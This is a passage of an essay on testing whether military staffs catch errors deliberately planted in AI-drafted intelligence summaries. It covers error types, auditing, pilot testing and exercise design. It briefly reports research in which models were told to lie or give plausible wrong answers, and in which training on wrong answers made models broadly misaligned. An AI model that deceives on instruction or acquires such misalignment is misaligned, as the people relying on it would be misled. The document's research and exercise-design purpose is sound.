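Projected threats sometimes look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners saw technical flaws in 24% of the images, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They judged the scenario unrealistic in 26%, such as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The rate was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside a bag.

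The same researchers showed these images to 83 other screeners in a simulated task to measure how artefacts affect scores. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that odd angles made threats easier to detect, but threats that passed through other objects were no easier to find. The researchers' explanation is that a tilted object catches the eye before the screener knows what it is, whereas a screener has to pick out the bomb before noticing that it is inside a heel. They estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

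Placing the fakes where they were easy to spot mattered much more. When the researchers left out the images of simple, uncluttered baggage, the detection rate dropped by about 10 percentage points. A test with technically perfect fakes would still inflate the detection rate if it kept putting them in plain view.

In a staff exercise, the equivalent of a tilted bomb might be a planted sentence with a different date format from the rest of the summary, while a planted claim that contradicts the paragraph above it would be like the gun on the purse. The airport results suggest that controllers should worry about both flaws, but more about contradictions.

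### What carries over to a staff

A detection rate of 88% for bombs in X-rays doesn't indicate how many false sentences a staff would catch. A screener recognises a shape in a few seconds, and everything needed to recognise it is on the screen. An officer who reads that a bridge can bear 60 tonnes can't tell from the sentence whether it is true. Someone has to find the engineers' report, which may take hours.

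An exercise would also produce far less data than airport screening. Each screener at the European airport saw an average of 345 planted threats per half-year, which implies about 12,000 bags at the 2.9% planting rate. If a headquarters read 300 statements from its model during a week-long exercise, controllers planting errors at the same rate would plant about nine for the entire staff. Even if every officer received ten, and officers differed as much as the screeners did in the first half-year, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.2, meaning that about four-fifths of the variation between officers' scores would be chance. This is a serious objection to the individual warnings that Hunter and colleagues propose after a reliance drill, at least when a warning is based on a single exercise.

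Pooling results across a headquarters is more promising, because the aim is then to estimate the staff's overall catch rate rather than to rank its members. Pooling also suits the way a staff checks work in layers. In this respect, a planted-error exercise is more like the covert tests, which can include bag searches and pat-downs as well as the X-ray screen. Covert tests are also scarce, averaging about 2.5 per screener over four years in the European study.

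Immediate feedback is harder to copy in a staff exercise. A projected bomb disappears after one decision, and the screener learns from the mistake at once. If controllers corrected a staff as soon as it missed a false cargo entry, they would never find out whether the entry would have reached the boarding order. To follow the error through the headquarters, they have to hold their feedback until the debriefing.

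A fixed response time can work in military exercises too, but it needs to be longer, because an officer who hasn't challenged a line after ten seconds may still catch the error. Controllers could set the deadline at the moment when the product leaves the headquarters, or when someone acts on it, as long as they decide this before the exercise starts.

Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only ever meet projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the feedback shows that the system hasn't added a threat. Similarly, a staff officer who challenges a sentence may drop the challenge when a controller replies that it isn't one of the planted errors, even though the sentence could still contain an error the model made itself.

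## Which errors should be planted, and how?

The organisers of a staff exercise need a stock of false statements to plant, just as airport screening software needs a library of threat images. Seven types cover most of the errors a language model is likely to make in staff work.

| Type of error | Staff example |
| --- | --- |
| Invented unit or source | The draft cites a report from a patrol that never went out. |
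| Real source misreported | A prisoner said his company was out of fuel, but the draft says his whole brigade is. |
| Wrong grid reference or time | A convoy due at 21:00 appears in the draft as due at 12:00. |
| Faulty arithmetic | Three depots hold 120, 80 and 60 tonnes of fuel, and the draft gives the total as 290. |
| Dropped caveat | An unconfirmed sighting of mines becomes a minefield. |
| Inference stated as fact | Trucks have gathered near a depot, and the draft says the enemy is withdrawing. |
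| Plan that breaks a resource limit | The plan moves 900 soldiers at once in trucks that hold 600. |

Researchers who test how well people or software detect hallucinations use similar categories. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, survey classifications that include numeric, temporal and geographic errors, invented content and opinion stated as fact. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) adds fabricated or wrongly attributed sources, and speculation presented as certainty. Frunzeti, Tomoiagă and Coșereanu (2025), in *Effects of AI Hallucinations on Military Systems*, give the example of a model that invents an enemy weapon's capabilities. They cite no source for their main military incident, a drone that reportedly misclassified civilian infrastructure in 2022, so their article is better evidence for the category than for its frequency.

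The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the staff's AI model makes most often. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed language models' existing errors before choosing which kinds to plant. Numbers and dates were wrong especially often. A headquarters could do the same by logging every correction its officers make to the model's drafts for a few weeks before the exercise. The log will leave out errors that nobody noticed, so organisers should also check a sample of drafts line by line.

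A model can also mislead by leaving something out, as Donovan did with Taiwan at the Army War College. Omissions are harder to score than false statements because there is no sentence for an officer to challenge. Every summary leaves out most of its source material, so controllers have to decide which gaps count as errors, and experienced officers may disagree. An officer who asks "Anything on the eastern ford?" may have noticed a gap or may ask that every morning. False alarms are also hard to score, because nobody can list everything that a summary was right to leave out.

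Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted 13 types of error in AI-written medical answers, but left the two omission types out of the part of their study that checked answers claim by claim. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 AI-written documents, one of them missing content. Controllers can plant omissions if they list beforehand the facts that a summary must contain, delete one or two, and score those gaps separately. A dropped caveat is easier to score than other omissions because it leaves a sentence that claims more than its source supports.

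### Conditions for a fair planted error

A fair planted error is false in the scenario, and the staff can disprove it with material they can reach in the time available. It also bears on a decision and resembles the model's real errors. An error that fails any of these conditions distorts the result.

A planted error can become true during an exercise. Suppose controllers plant a statement that an enemy company has reached a village, and two hours later the simulation moves the company there. An officer who then reads the statement and accepts it is right, but controllers scoring from their answer key will record a miss. The safest errors to plant concern facts that stay fixed during play, such as the load limit of a bridge or the contents of a report already on file.

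The staff should be able to disprove every planted error with evidence they can reach in the time they have. An engineers' report that disproves an error is no use if it's on a network that the watch officer has no account for, or if it takes an hour to find and the order goes out in thirty minutes. If the staff can't disprove an error, they can catch it only by distrusting the model in general, and they would score well for suspicion rather than for checking. An officer from outside the exercise, with the same files and accounts as the staff, should try to disprove each error while a controller times the attempt.

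Time also limits how much the staff can check. At five minutes each, 200 statements would take nearly 17 hours. Few headquarters could spare that, so officers have to choose what to check and will miss some errors because of their workload. Those misses are still a valid finding about the headquarters, as long as an officer who doubted the statement could have disproved it in time.

If a planted error affects no decision, a staff that misses it will look careless even when it has set sensible priorities. An officer who lets a misspelt village name pass, for example, may be using the time well. Farrow and colleagues tested the importance of their errors by asking 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, whether each error would change a diagnosis or treatment. Two people reviewed each of 117 pairs of answers, and they said yes in 80.3% of the reviews. But the two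 reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the pairs. Much of the disagreement concerned errors such as invented evidence and overconfidence, which change how sure a doctor is without necessarily changing what the doctor does.

Staff officers will probably disagree about whether a given invented source, dropped caveat or inference stated as fact matters. Controllers should therefore write down which decision each planted error ought to affect, and replace any error for which they can't name one.

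Planted errors that are cruder than the model's own make a staff look better at catching errors than it is, and subtler ones make it look worse. Organisers can check for a mismatch by mixing planted errors with the model's own and asking officers who aren't taking part to pick out the planted ones. If the officers do much better than chance, the planted errors are recognisably different from the model's own.

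### Natural errors, edited text or a model told to err?

Natural errors collected from the staff's own model are the most realistic. Qiu and colleagues decided against natural errors because they are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, and they vary between models. An exercise would have the same problems. If 2% of a model's statements are false, controllers have to check about 1,000 statements to find 20 errors, and some of those will be trivial or impossible to disprove.

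Belikova and Rykov describe a middle course, in which researchers arrange conditions that make a model more likely to err. One set of test questions withheld the text the model needed to answer them. Controllers could likewise keep the engineers' report from the model but leave it in the staff's files, then ask the model for the bridge's load limit. If the model invents a figure, both the error and its wording come from the model. But a set made this way would contain too many errors caused by missing information and too few caused by misreading.

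Controllers have the most control when they edit a correct draft by hand, because they choose which fact to alter and know exactly what is wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study with human reviewers, used deliberately altered texts for this reason, and people checked that each one contained exactly one intended error.

The main danger of editing is leaving a cue that reveals the error without any check of the facts. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used several kinds of edit to test whether an AI judge really assesses mathematical reasoning. One edit deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the final answer back on a new line, which left a visible break. Another replaced every occurrence of the correct answer with the same wrong number, so the text stayed consistent.

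A controller who raises a bridge's load limit from 40 to 60 tonnes in one paragraph must make the same change in every other paragraph that mentions it. Otherwise, an officer can spot the contradiction without opening the engineers' report. The altered limit still counts as one planted error, however often it appears. Revision histories can also reveal the edit, so controllers should paste the finished text into a new file.

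Farrow and colleagues automated the editing but kept much of the control over what changed. One model inserted a single error into an otherwise unchanged answer and recorded what it had changed. A program then rejected edits that were too large; for a wrong dose, the limit was six tokens (words or pieces of words) removed or changed and six added. Another model checked that the error was present, could affect a patient's care and read fluently. Inserting the errors cost $317 in fees for nearly 14,000 pairs of original and altered answers, or about two cents a pair.

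The third method, which Hunter and colleagues demonstrated for the reliance drill, is to give the model hidden instructions to make errors as it writes. This is quick, but controllers have less control over the errors, which may not be typical. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, without guidance, produced an implausible mix of student programming errors. The mix became realistic when the researchers described common errors and how often they occur. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason for such difficulties. A capable model can't discard its knowledge, which still shapes its answers when it plays a novice.

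Researchers can measure how closely artificial errors match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplication problems that a model got wrong and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point where each solution first went wrong. Nearly all of the model's own errors appeared among the artificial ones. The possible mistakes in an intelligence summary are far more varied, so a similar test would be much harder.

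Whether a model will make errors when told to depends on the model and the request. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) found that LLaMA-2-70B could lie when told to, but that it could be difficult to get a wrong answer from it, and harder still from smaller models. Newer models usually comply. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write posts making false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 requests (2.4%), Claude Opus 5 refused 3 of 540 (0.6%), and the other eight refused none.

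Some models were far more likely to refuse requests for misleading arguments, such as attacks on an opponent's character. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47.3% of these requests and GPT-5.5 refused 52.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused. When the request came from a supposed debate coach who wanted examples for students, refusals almost disappeared in all four models, but the models then named the trick they were using in 89% to 99% of responses. These rates may not apply to factual errors, but a model told it is helping with a training exercise might also label its own mistake.

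In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) told a model to give plausible wrong answers to trivia questions, then had GPT-4o discard refusals, answers that hinted at the deception and answers that were actually correct. They also produced a set of correct answers under the same style rules, which made it harder to tell true from false by tone or length. Controllers should screen their planted errors in the same way and produce the correct material under the same style rules as the errors.

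Exercise planners should not train a model to make errors. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did so to study the risk, and found that training on wrong answers also made models behave badly on unrelated questions. With wrong mathematics, the share of misaligned answers (those at odds with how developers want a model to behave) rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. Planners can remove an instruction to make errors after the exercise, whereas training changes the model itself.

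For most exercises, the best compromise is to have the staff's model write an honest draft, then alter selected statements by hand or with a second model. Controllers can base these changes on the log of natural errors. This method keeps most of the model's wording, and controllers know every change. Qiu and colleagues provide some evidence that planted errors are a useful substitute for natural ones. Across 14 language models, those better at detecting planted errors also tended to be better at detecting natural ones. But human officers may not show the same pattern.

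### Freezing and auditing the text

Controllers should save the finished text before the exercise and deliver exactly that version. A model can word the same summary differently and make new errors each time it runs. If it writes the summary during the exercise, nobody will have checked the statements around the planted error, and two headquarters may take different tests.

Freezing the drafts makes the exercise somewhat less realistic, because officers may normally question the model as well as read its drafts. One solution is to keep the live model available, log the questions officers ask it, and count any answer that exposes a planted error as a legitimate check.

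Before freezing the text, controllers need to audit all of it, including the parts they haven't altered. Farrow and colleagues' automated checker, which compared claims with search results, flagged about 78% of the planted errors it was tested on. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but the researchers hadn't verified those answers, so they couldn't tell whether the checker had found real errors or raised false alarms. Controllers would face the same problem if officers challenged statements that nobody had verified.

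In an audit, two officers who know the scenario independently trace every statement to its source. They then settle their disagreements and delete anything they can't establish as true or false. For errors planted in financial documents, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) used a model to filter out unsuitable ones, then had five experts check the rest, partly to remove edits that might introduce unintended errors.

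Plans need an additional comparison, because a plan to move 900 soldiers can look reasonable even when there are too few trucks to carry them. *OptArgus* (2026) dealt with a similar difficulty in optimisation models, which describe problems such as scheduling under limits in mathematical terms. Experts compared each altered model with a certified correct original and with a description of the intended error. Controllers could do the same with a plan, using its original version and the list of available resources.

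To count false alarms, controllers need clean items, which are the audited statements left unaltered. These should resemble the planted errors. If every planted error is a number and most clean items are descriptions, an officer who challenges every number will score well without checking anything. A summary with wrong grid references should therefore also contain many correct ones. Controllers should also lightly reword some clean items so that signs of editing don't reveal the errors. If two headquarters take the test, controllers can prepare two versions, with some statements true in one and false in the other.

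### Piloting and grading difficulty

It is hard to predict how difficult an error will be to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect. The share who found and fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, a difference that an earlier pilot with six other people hadn't revealed. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

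Pilots therefore need more people than that, and even ten give only a rough estimate. If five out of ten officers catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 19% to 81%. A pilot of ten can identify errors that almost everyone or almost no one catches, but it can't rank the ones in between. When nobody catches an error, controllers should check that officers could have found the evidence before deciding that the error is hard. Officers in the pilot can't take the test later, because they know the answers.

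Controllers should grade difficulty separately from severity, meaning the harm an error would do if nobody caught it. Qiu and colleagues graded difficulty as obvious, moderate or subtle, while *Cross-Context Review* graded severity as critical, major or minor. An error's difficulty may not match its severity. In Farrow and colleagues' study, clinicians strongly agreed that wrong doses could change a patient's treatment, yet the scoring checklists used in medical AI tests often failed to penalise them. In a headquarters, two swapped digits in a target's grid reference could be easy to overlook and could kill people.

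A model's rating of how wrong a statement is can't replace a pilot test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had a model rate how wrong answers were on a scale from 1 to 10, then sorted the answers into five groups. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, "Madrid" was in the mildest group, "London" in the middle one and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" in the most extreme. But anyone who knows the tower is in Paris will reject Madrid as quickly as London.

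The number of steps needed to disprove a planted error is a good starting point for grading its difficulty. An easy error contradicts another line in the same summary, a medium one contradicts a single source document, and a hard one requires an officer to combine several documents. Exercise designers can then use the pilot's results to correct the grades.

### An intelligence summary with 200 statements

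Suppose a division, a formation of 10,000 or more soldiers, plans to cross the fictional River Orlen at 04:00 tomorrow. Before the exercise, its language model condenses 38 reports into a draft intelligence summary that includes a plan for drone flights. Controllers split the draft into statements that an officer can check separately. "The battalion reached Tarn at 05:00 with 14 tanks" becomes three statements, about the place, the time and the number of tanks. Belikova and Rykov point out that results depend on how researchers divide a text into claims, so controllers should decide how to split the draft before anyone takes the test.

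The draft contains 212 checkable statements. Two auditors find seven natural errors and five statements whose truth they can't establish. Controllers delete all 12, which leaves 200 verified statements, and then alter 20 of those, so the summary has 20 planted errors and 180 verified clean items. After a second audit to check that the changes haven't introduced other errors, the controllers freeze the text. The staff receives it at 06:00.

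The 20 errors consist of three invented units or sources, four misreported sources, four wrong grid references or times, three faulty sums, two dropped caveats, two inferences stated as fact and two breaches of resource limits. Five are easy, ten are medium and five are hard. One statement in ten is false, probably more than a good model would get wrong. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* limited the number of errors in each document to keep it realistic. More errors give controllers more results to count but may make the staff more suspicious than usual.

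Five of the planted errors are shown here.

| Type | Planted statement | Evidence that exposes it | Consequence if nobody catches it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented unit | Report 41 places the enemy's 14th Rocket Battalion in Tarn forest. | The log of reports ends at 38, and the list of enemy units has no such battalion. | Drones search an empty forest. | 09:00, when drone crews receive their morning tasks |
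| Source misreported | The engineers say the Orlen bridge can bear 60 tonnes. | The engineers' report gives a limit of 40 tonnes. | Tanks weighing 55 tonnes are sent over a bridge that can't hold them. | 10:00, when the movement order leaves |
| Wrong grid reference | An enemy artillery battery is at 4271 8836. | The drone report places it at 4217 8836. | The division shells a point 540 metres east of the battery. | 11:00, when the commander approves the targets |
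| Faulty arithmetic | The enemy has 24 tanks on the far bank. | Three reports count 14, 11 and 9 tanks, a total of 34. | The assault force takes too few anti-tank weapons. | 13:00, when the commander sets the size of the force |
| Resource limit broken | Two drones will watch the crossing site without a break from 18:00 to 06:00. | The drone unit's status report allows each drone one four-hour flight. | Nobody watches the site for at least four hours. | 16:00, when drone crews receive their night orders |

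Each deadline is the moment when the error would first affect an order or a decision. An officer who challenges the bridge's limit at 09:30 can still stop the movement order, but by 10:30 the tanks already have their route. The bridge error is of medium difficulty because one document exposes it. The tank count is hard because an officer has to find three reports and add up their figures.

Controllers also need to check when each piece of evidence becomes available. If the engineers' report reached the staff at 09:50, officers would have only ten minutes to find it, read it and stop the order. A miss would then be very weak evidence of how carefully they check.

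## Should the test be a wargame, a command-post exercise or a test event?

A test event is the best setting for measuring how many planted errors staffs catch, because organisers can give many teams the same text, files and deadlines. A command-post exercise is better for finding out whether staffs catch as many errors under a headquarters' normal workload, and for tracing a missed error from desk to desk. An ordinary wargame suits neither purpose well, though organisers can run a short, repeated one almost like a test event.

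### How the settings differ

| | Wargame | Command-post exercise | Test event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control over conditions | Low, unless organisers restrict the players' moves | Low, because events follow from the staff's decisions | High |
| Number of comparable staffs | One or a few teams | Usually one headquarters | Many small teams, if enough officers are free |
| Realism of workload | Low, with a few large decisions | High, with message traffic, meetings and shifts | Only as high as the organisers make it |
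| Sources for checking | Often just a short briefing | The staff's own files and systems | A set of files prepared for the test |
| Conflict with the event's main purpose | Serious | Moderate to serious | Slight |

Access to sources is the easiest requirement to overlook. A wargame player whose briefing gives the load limit of the Orlen bridge can't check the figure against the engineers' report if nobody has written one. Organisers would have to write that report and the others behind the briefing. A command-post exercise already has such reports because the staff needs them for its ordinary work.

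Staff officers check some information by asking people instead of consulting files, and in an exercise the control group plays those people. Corson and Kuemmerlein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the load this creates. They run the final exercise of the US Army's course for civil affairs soldiers, who work with local populations and authorities. Their controllers answer trainees' questions, decide the results of events, release injects and manage role-players, and the usual limit is "manpower and time". If an officer who doubts the bridge figure asks the engineers at 09:00 and an overworked controller replies at 11:00, the movement order has already gone out. The officer did check, so the controllers should record the question as a challenge and attribute the delay to themselves.

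Corson and Kuemmerlein recommend using a language model to keep the scenario consistent and to write replies for characters such as a fire chief or a mayor. Checking consistency would help with planted errors, since a model could flag a new event that would make one of them true. Writing replies is riskier, because a model playing the engineer might confirm the false limit of 60 tonnes, and the exercise itself would then mislead an officer who had checked properly. Corson and Kuemmerlein treat all AI output as a draft that a human must release. For any question that involves a planted error, controllers should go further and write the reply in advance.

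Planted errors can also defeat the event's purpose. The sponsor of a wargame may want to know whether a fleet could stay supplied for a month. If the players plan with a false fuel figure, the result won't apply to the real fleet. In a command-post exercise, a commander who wanted to practise a river crossing may spend the day rerouting tanks. Controllers can limit the damage by having an engineer telephone with the bridge's true load limit after the movement order has gone out but before the tanks set off. They can still record that the staff missed the error, and the crossing can go ahead.

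### Why free play makes staffs hard to compare

In free play, the players' decisions determine how the scenario unfolds. Suppose two headquarters receive the same Orlen summary at 06:00. One catches the false load limit at 07:00 and moves the crossing to a ford upstream. The summary's faulty plan for drones to watch the old crossing site no longer matters, so nobody checks it. The other headquarters misses the error and issues the movement order. At noon a scouting party reports that the bridge is too weak. The staff spends the afternoon finding new routes, and nobody reads the drone plan before its 16:00 deadline.

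Controllers would record a miss on the drone plan for both headquarters, although one had sensibly ignored it and the other had run out of time. The totals for all 20 errors would also be hard to compare, because the first catch or miss changed which later errors mattered and how much time the staff had to look for them.

The simplest remedy is to compare the staffs only until their paths separate. Both headquarters had the same text, files and workload until 07:00. After that, the record can still show how an error spread, but it can't be used to compare catch rates.

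Running several teams in parallel shows how much results vary between teams given identical material, although it doesn't stop their exercises from diverging. If ten teams catch between 4 and 15 of the 20 errors, a difference of three errors between two headquarters means little. Organisers should assign officers to teams at random, so that the most experienced don't all end up on one team.

Fixed decision points bring the teams back to the same situation. At 09:00 every team submits its choice of crossing site and its reasons, and the controllers record them. The next headquarters up then sends a message ordering all the teams to cross at a third site, whatever they chose, and they receive new documents. Because every team gets the same order, none can tell from it who was right. But officers may resent having their decisions overruled every two hours, and a staff that expects to be overruled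 may put less effort into its next decision.

Short vignettes separate the tasks completely. Each lasts an hour or two and has its own river, units and files, so catching an error in one can't change the facts of the next. However, a vignette has no shift changes, and an error can't spread through two days of documents. Vignettes also take a lot of writing, since four of them need four sets of reports. Corson and Kuemmerlein say a team of two, with AI's help, took on rewriting more than 2,000 pages of exercise material. That makes several vignettes seem feasible, though people still have to audit every statement that the score depends on.

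### Four versions of the same task

Suppose each team has to recommend where and when the division should cross the Orlen, and every team has the 38 original reports. Organisers can then vary what else the team receives:

- a summary without errors, labelled as the model's work
- the same summary with planted errors and the same label
- the summary with planted errors, labelled as the work of a captain in the intelligence section
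- no summary, so that the team works from the reports alone

Comparing decisions made with the clean and faulty AI summaries shows how the errors affect those decisions. The NATO deepfake experiment reported no such comparison. If three in ten teams send tanks over the weak bridge even with a clean summary, because they never considered the tanks' weight, the planted error can't explain every case in which teams do so with a faulty one. The two versions also share 180 true statements. If teams challenge those more often in the faulty version, finding one error has probably made them suspicious of the rest.

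Changing the label from the model to the captain while keeping the text the same isolates the effect of what officers believe about the drafter. The West Point cadets followed humans and algorithms about equally often, but they were judging single pictures and had no drafter to question. A staff can telephone a captain and ask where a figure came from. Unless controllers want to include that advantage, they should say the captain is off shift and switch off the live model. The text must also be plausible as a captain's work, because officers won't believe the label if it reads like a chatbot's.

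A team without a summary has no planted errors to catch, so it has no catch rate. Organisers have to compare it with the other teams on its recommendation, the false statements in its final product and the time it took. This shows whether the staff would have done better unaided.

The clean summary makes AI look better than it is, because auditors have already removed the model's natural errors. The faulty one makes it look worse if it has more errors than usual. Suppose, for illustration, that a workable crossing is chosen by 80% of teams without AI, 90% of teams with a clean summary and 60% of teams with a faulty one. If a share *p* of the model's ordinary summaries are as bad as the faulty one and the rest are clean, teams with AI will succeed in (90 − 30*p*)% of cases. The AI then helps only if *p* is below one-third. Organisers therefore need all three conditions, plus an estimate of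 how often the model errs in practice.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, plans a similar comparison. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the unit wants a system that can test any contractor's AI and let experts assess workload and performance for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The AI-alone condition is easy to add to a planted-error test. Controllers copy the faulty summary straight into the orders, so all 20 errors survive, and any drop below 20 when a staff is present is the staff's contribution.

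Each team can do all four versions if the organisers have four vignettes and rotate the conditions:

| Team | Vignette 1 | Vignette 2 | Vignette 3 | Vignette 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Clean AI | Faulty AI | Faulty, "human" | No AI |
| B | Faulty AI | No AI | Clean AI | Faulty, "human" |
| C | Faulty, "human" | Clean AI | No AI | Faulty AI |
| D | No AI | Faulty, "human" | Faulty AI | Clean AI |

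Every condition appears once in each vignette, so an unusually easy vignette helps all four conditions equally. Each condition also directly follows each of the others exactly once, because a team that has just found errors may read the next summary more warily. The rotation spreads this effect evenly but doesn't remove it. Giving each team only one condition would remove it, but would require four times as many teams for the same number of results.

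### Adding time pressure and fatigue

Organisers could vary time pressure by giving some teams 90 minutes for each vignette and others 45. The shorter limit still has to leave enough time for the slowest single check.

Fatigue is harder to arrange. Some teams could start at 08:00 after a night's sleep and others at 02:00 after a full day awake. The second group would be both short of sleep and working at an unusual hour. Separating those two effects would require a third group, also starting at 02:00, that had slept during the day.

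Two time limits and two levels of fatigue make four combinations. Each combination needs four teams to complete the rotation, so the test needs 16 teams, or 96 officers in teams of six. Even then, each version of the summary would have only four results under each combination, too few to detect much besides a very large effect. If officers are scarce, the human label is the first condition to drop, because the West Point result suggests it makes little difference.

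To test whether tiredness makes staffs miss errors, organisers must decide which staffs will be tired instead of comparing those that happen to be tired with those that don't. In free play, a staff that misses an error may have to work all night to repair the damage. It would then be tired and have a poor catch rate, but the missed error would have caused the tiredness.

Michael Hay, the Army psychologist whose account of NASA's cockpit experiments appeared earlier, wants the Army to run experiments of this kind in its most realistic training. In his Modern War Institute article, he argues that academic studies can't reproduce extreme fatigue, sustained danger, failing communications and the pressure of life-and-death decisions. He proposes experiments at combat training centres, where whole units fight mock battles, and in wargames at military schools. Researchers would vary the stress,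 fatigue or tempo and measure how soldiers' use of AI changed. They would also vary how the AI presents its advice, for instance with confidence scores, ranked lists or colour codes.

Hay suggests that a sleep-deprived unit might make far more AI-related errors than a rested one, and he hopes to find limits for staffs like those the Army already sets for its machines. An M1 Abrams tank, for example, has systems that stop it overheating. A staff might have a rule that nobody awake for more than 20 hours can be the only person to check a summary. No experiment has yet shown where to set such a limit, or whether performance declines suddenly enough for a limit to make sense.

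A test in a quiet room can't show how a staff checks AI output at the end of three hard days, but realism alone won't provide a comparison between rested and tired staffs. At a training centre, a commander may reasonably refuse to keep half the staff awake for an experiment, and no two units will fight quite the same battle. Researchers would probably have to insert a short, fixed task into the larger exercise, such as a one-hour review of a frozen summary at a set point in each unit's schedule. They could assign some units to do it early, while rested, and others to do it late.

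### The argument over experimental wargames

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argue for tight control in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published by War on the Rocks. They want wargames to work like scientific experiments, in which organisers control the variables, run the game many times and test a stated hypothesis. Most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had not adequately measured statistical significance, allowed for bias or run enough control games.

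League and Dawson had AI models play two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. The models found ways out of the crisis in two versions of the game, but used nuclear weapons in a third, after League and Dawson gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its terms. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. League and Dawson's game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Its players at first had no set goals and could make any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson can't tell which difference mattered. A planted-error test would have the same problem if one headquarters received both subtler errors and less time than another.

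League and Dawson admit that human players are very hard to control. Players have different backgrounds, their condition changes from day to day, and they tend to act more readily in a game than they would in reality. This readiness to act could lower the catch rate, since players who came to fight a battle may be reluctant to pause it while someone checks a cargo manifest. League and Dawson conclude that even a well-funded programme couldn't run enough human games to account for these variables. They therefore favour AI players, which can complete hundreds of games in hours.

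AI players can't replace the officers in a planted-error test, because the test measures the officers' checking. League and Dawson's advice is still useful for the rest of the set-up. They recommend using one fixed version of a model, stored locally if necessary, so that a vendor's update can't change it halfway through a study. Freezing the summary protects the text that officers read, but any live model they can question needs the same protection. League and Dawson also warn that repeating a test on one model gives a precise measurement of that model, biases included. Similarly, running forty vignettes with one headquarters would give a detailed picture of that headquarters but very little evidence about others.

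Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) give an opposing warning in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, also published in War on the Rocks. They write from the US Naval War College, which has run wargames since 1887, and consider it a basic misunderstanding to expect quantitative rigour from a wargame. In their view, a wargame explores how people decide under stress and with incomplete information, and its value lies in the players' discussions.

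Their main worry is false precision. Players can question and argue with a human umpire who rules that an aircraft carrier has survived a missile attack, but people often accept the same ruling from a computer model, even though the model's assumptions about a future war may be little better than guesses. So automation bias can affect the people running a game as well as the players. Players may also stop thinking about the enemy and start trying to beat the algorithm.

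The objection to statistics is weaker for planted errors than for the outcomes of wars. Controllers know a bridge's true limit, so they can count how many teams noticed that the planted one was false, whereas nobody can check a game's prediction of who would win in the Pacific. The concern about players' behaviour applies more directly. Officers who spend a wargame hunting for mistakes in the summary are trying to outwit the controllers, and may never have the discussion that the organisers came to hear.

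Compton and colleagues accept some use of technology, and suggest simulating likely engagements before the game to give umpires a range of probable results. The Naval War College already prepares tables of agreed probabilities for its umpires. Parallel teams would benefit from the same method, because if one umpire lets a column cross a damaged bridge and another doesn't, two teams that made the same mistake will face different consequences.

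Military schools may offer a compromise, because they have many officers of similar rank who can do the same task at the same time. In Small Wars Journal's *AI-First Professional Military Education* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Joyce of the US Army's Command and General Staff College proposes using classrooms to test how people judge AI recommendations before commanders rely on them in combat. His example is Athena, an AI assistant for grading essays. In a test on 50 exams that instructors had already graded, Athena's grade was within five percentage points of the instructor's on 84% of them.

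That trial compared the machine's grades with people's. It didn't test whether an instructor would notice a bad grade from Athena, which is the skill Joyce most wants to train. In a planted-error version, researchers would change a few of Athena's grades by, say, 15 points and show them to instructors along with the essays. Planting errors in intelligence summaries could test student officers in the same way, though students brought together for a course don't have the habits and loyalties of a staff that has worked together for a year.

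The most practical plan is to start with vignettes at a staff college, where organisers can run enough teams to learn which errors people miss and whether time pressure matters. They can then plant a few of the same errors in a command-post exercise. If college teams catch the false bridge limit eight times in ten and three headquarters in a row miss it, something about working in a headquarters probably makes the check harder. The exercise reports should show whether anyone opened the engineers' document.

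### What US test manuals require

US military testers have traditionally focused on a system's own performance and reliability, and neglected how the system fits in with its operators (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025, *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*). Official guidance now covers users as well, but its procedures have not yet been adapted to language models.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests, which try out AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate "the user's ability to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" and how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it goes beyond the limits of its expected performance. A planted-error test would be a direct way to meet the first requirement, but the manual's procedures don't call for one. They provide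 for erroneous data to test the AI model, not its users.

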